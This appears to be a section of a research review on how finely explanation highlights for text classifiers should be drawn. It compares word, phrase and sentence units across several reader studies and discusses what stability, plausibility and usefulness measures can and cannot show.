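Among recent reader studies, *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing granularity. Its tool lets people divide a text into any segments they like and then scores each segment. In one example, a language model advises against a restaurant for a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence scores identified the right two sentences, but did not show whether the advice depended on steak tartare being the only dish. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the scores showed that it did.

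Ten people made explanations with the tool. Four experts then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. They judged the human-made explanations most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 28% and 8% for the automatic methods. This is weak evidence because there were only four judges, and it concerns what people find helpful rather than how well they perform. Still, it suggests that the best unit can vary within a single text.

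Phrases also did well in an automated comparison. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations of predictions about pairs of texts that highlighted single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Single words had the best comprehensiveness. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency, agreed with human annotations better than single words did, and helped a second model the most in predicting the first model's output. The second model stood in for a human reader, so the helpfulness result still needs testing with people.

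Other recent studies tested word highlights or mixed highlights without a sentence-level alternative:

- Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written explanations of why a customer review seemed fake. The written explanations did better on measures such as understandability and satisfaction. Real and fake reviews use much the same words, so single words are poor evidence for this task.
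- Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, found that people ended up agreeing with incorrect AI advice about 61% of the time, whether or not they saw SHAP word highlights.
- Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, tested highlights and written explanations in a fact-checking system with 406 people. Explanations made the system seem more useful and easier to understand, but did not consistently improve performance and could make people overconfident.

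### What this means for choosing a reference

Stability, usefulness and agreement with annotators are separate properties, and an explanation can have one without the others. For example, a method that always highlights the first sentence of a review is perfectly stable, but on the Victor Hale review it would score zero against both human rationales and give a reader no information about the verdict. Sun treats usefulness, or "utility", as distinct from plausibility and faithfulness.

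The stability tests compare explanations only with one another, and the reader experiment compares people's answers with the correct labels. Neither shows whether marked words or marked sentences are a better standard for plausibility, so the finding that sentence explanations are often steadier is no reason to choose a sentence-level reference. Likewise, a high token F1 against marked sentences does not show that highlighting those sentences would help readers.

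To test whether agreement with human rationales makes a model's highlights more useful, researchers could add a group of readers who see the human rationale highlighted. If these readers label texts no better than readers who see no highlights, closer agreement is unlikely to make the model's highlights more useful for that task. This may be true of the film reviews, since readers already labeled 87% of them correctly without help.
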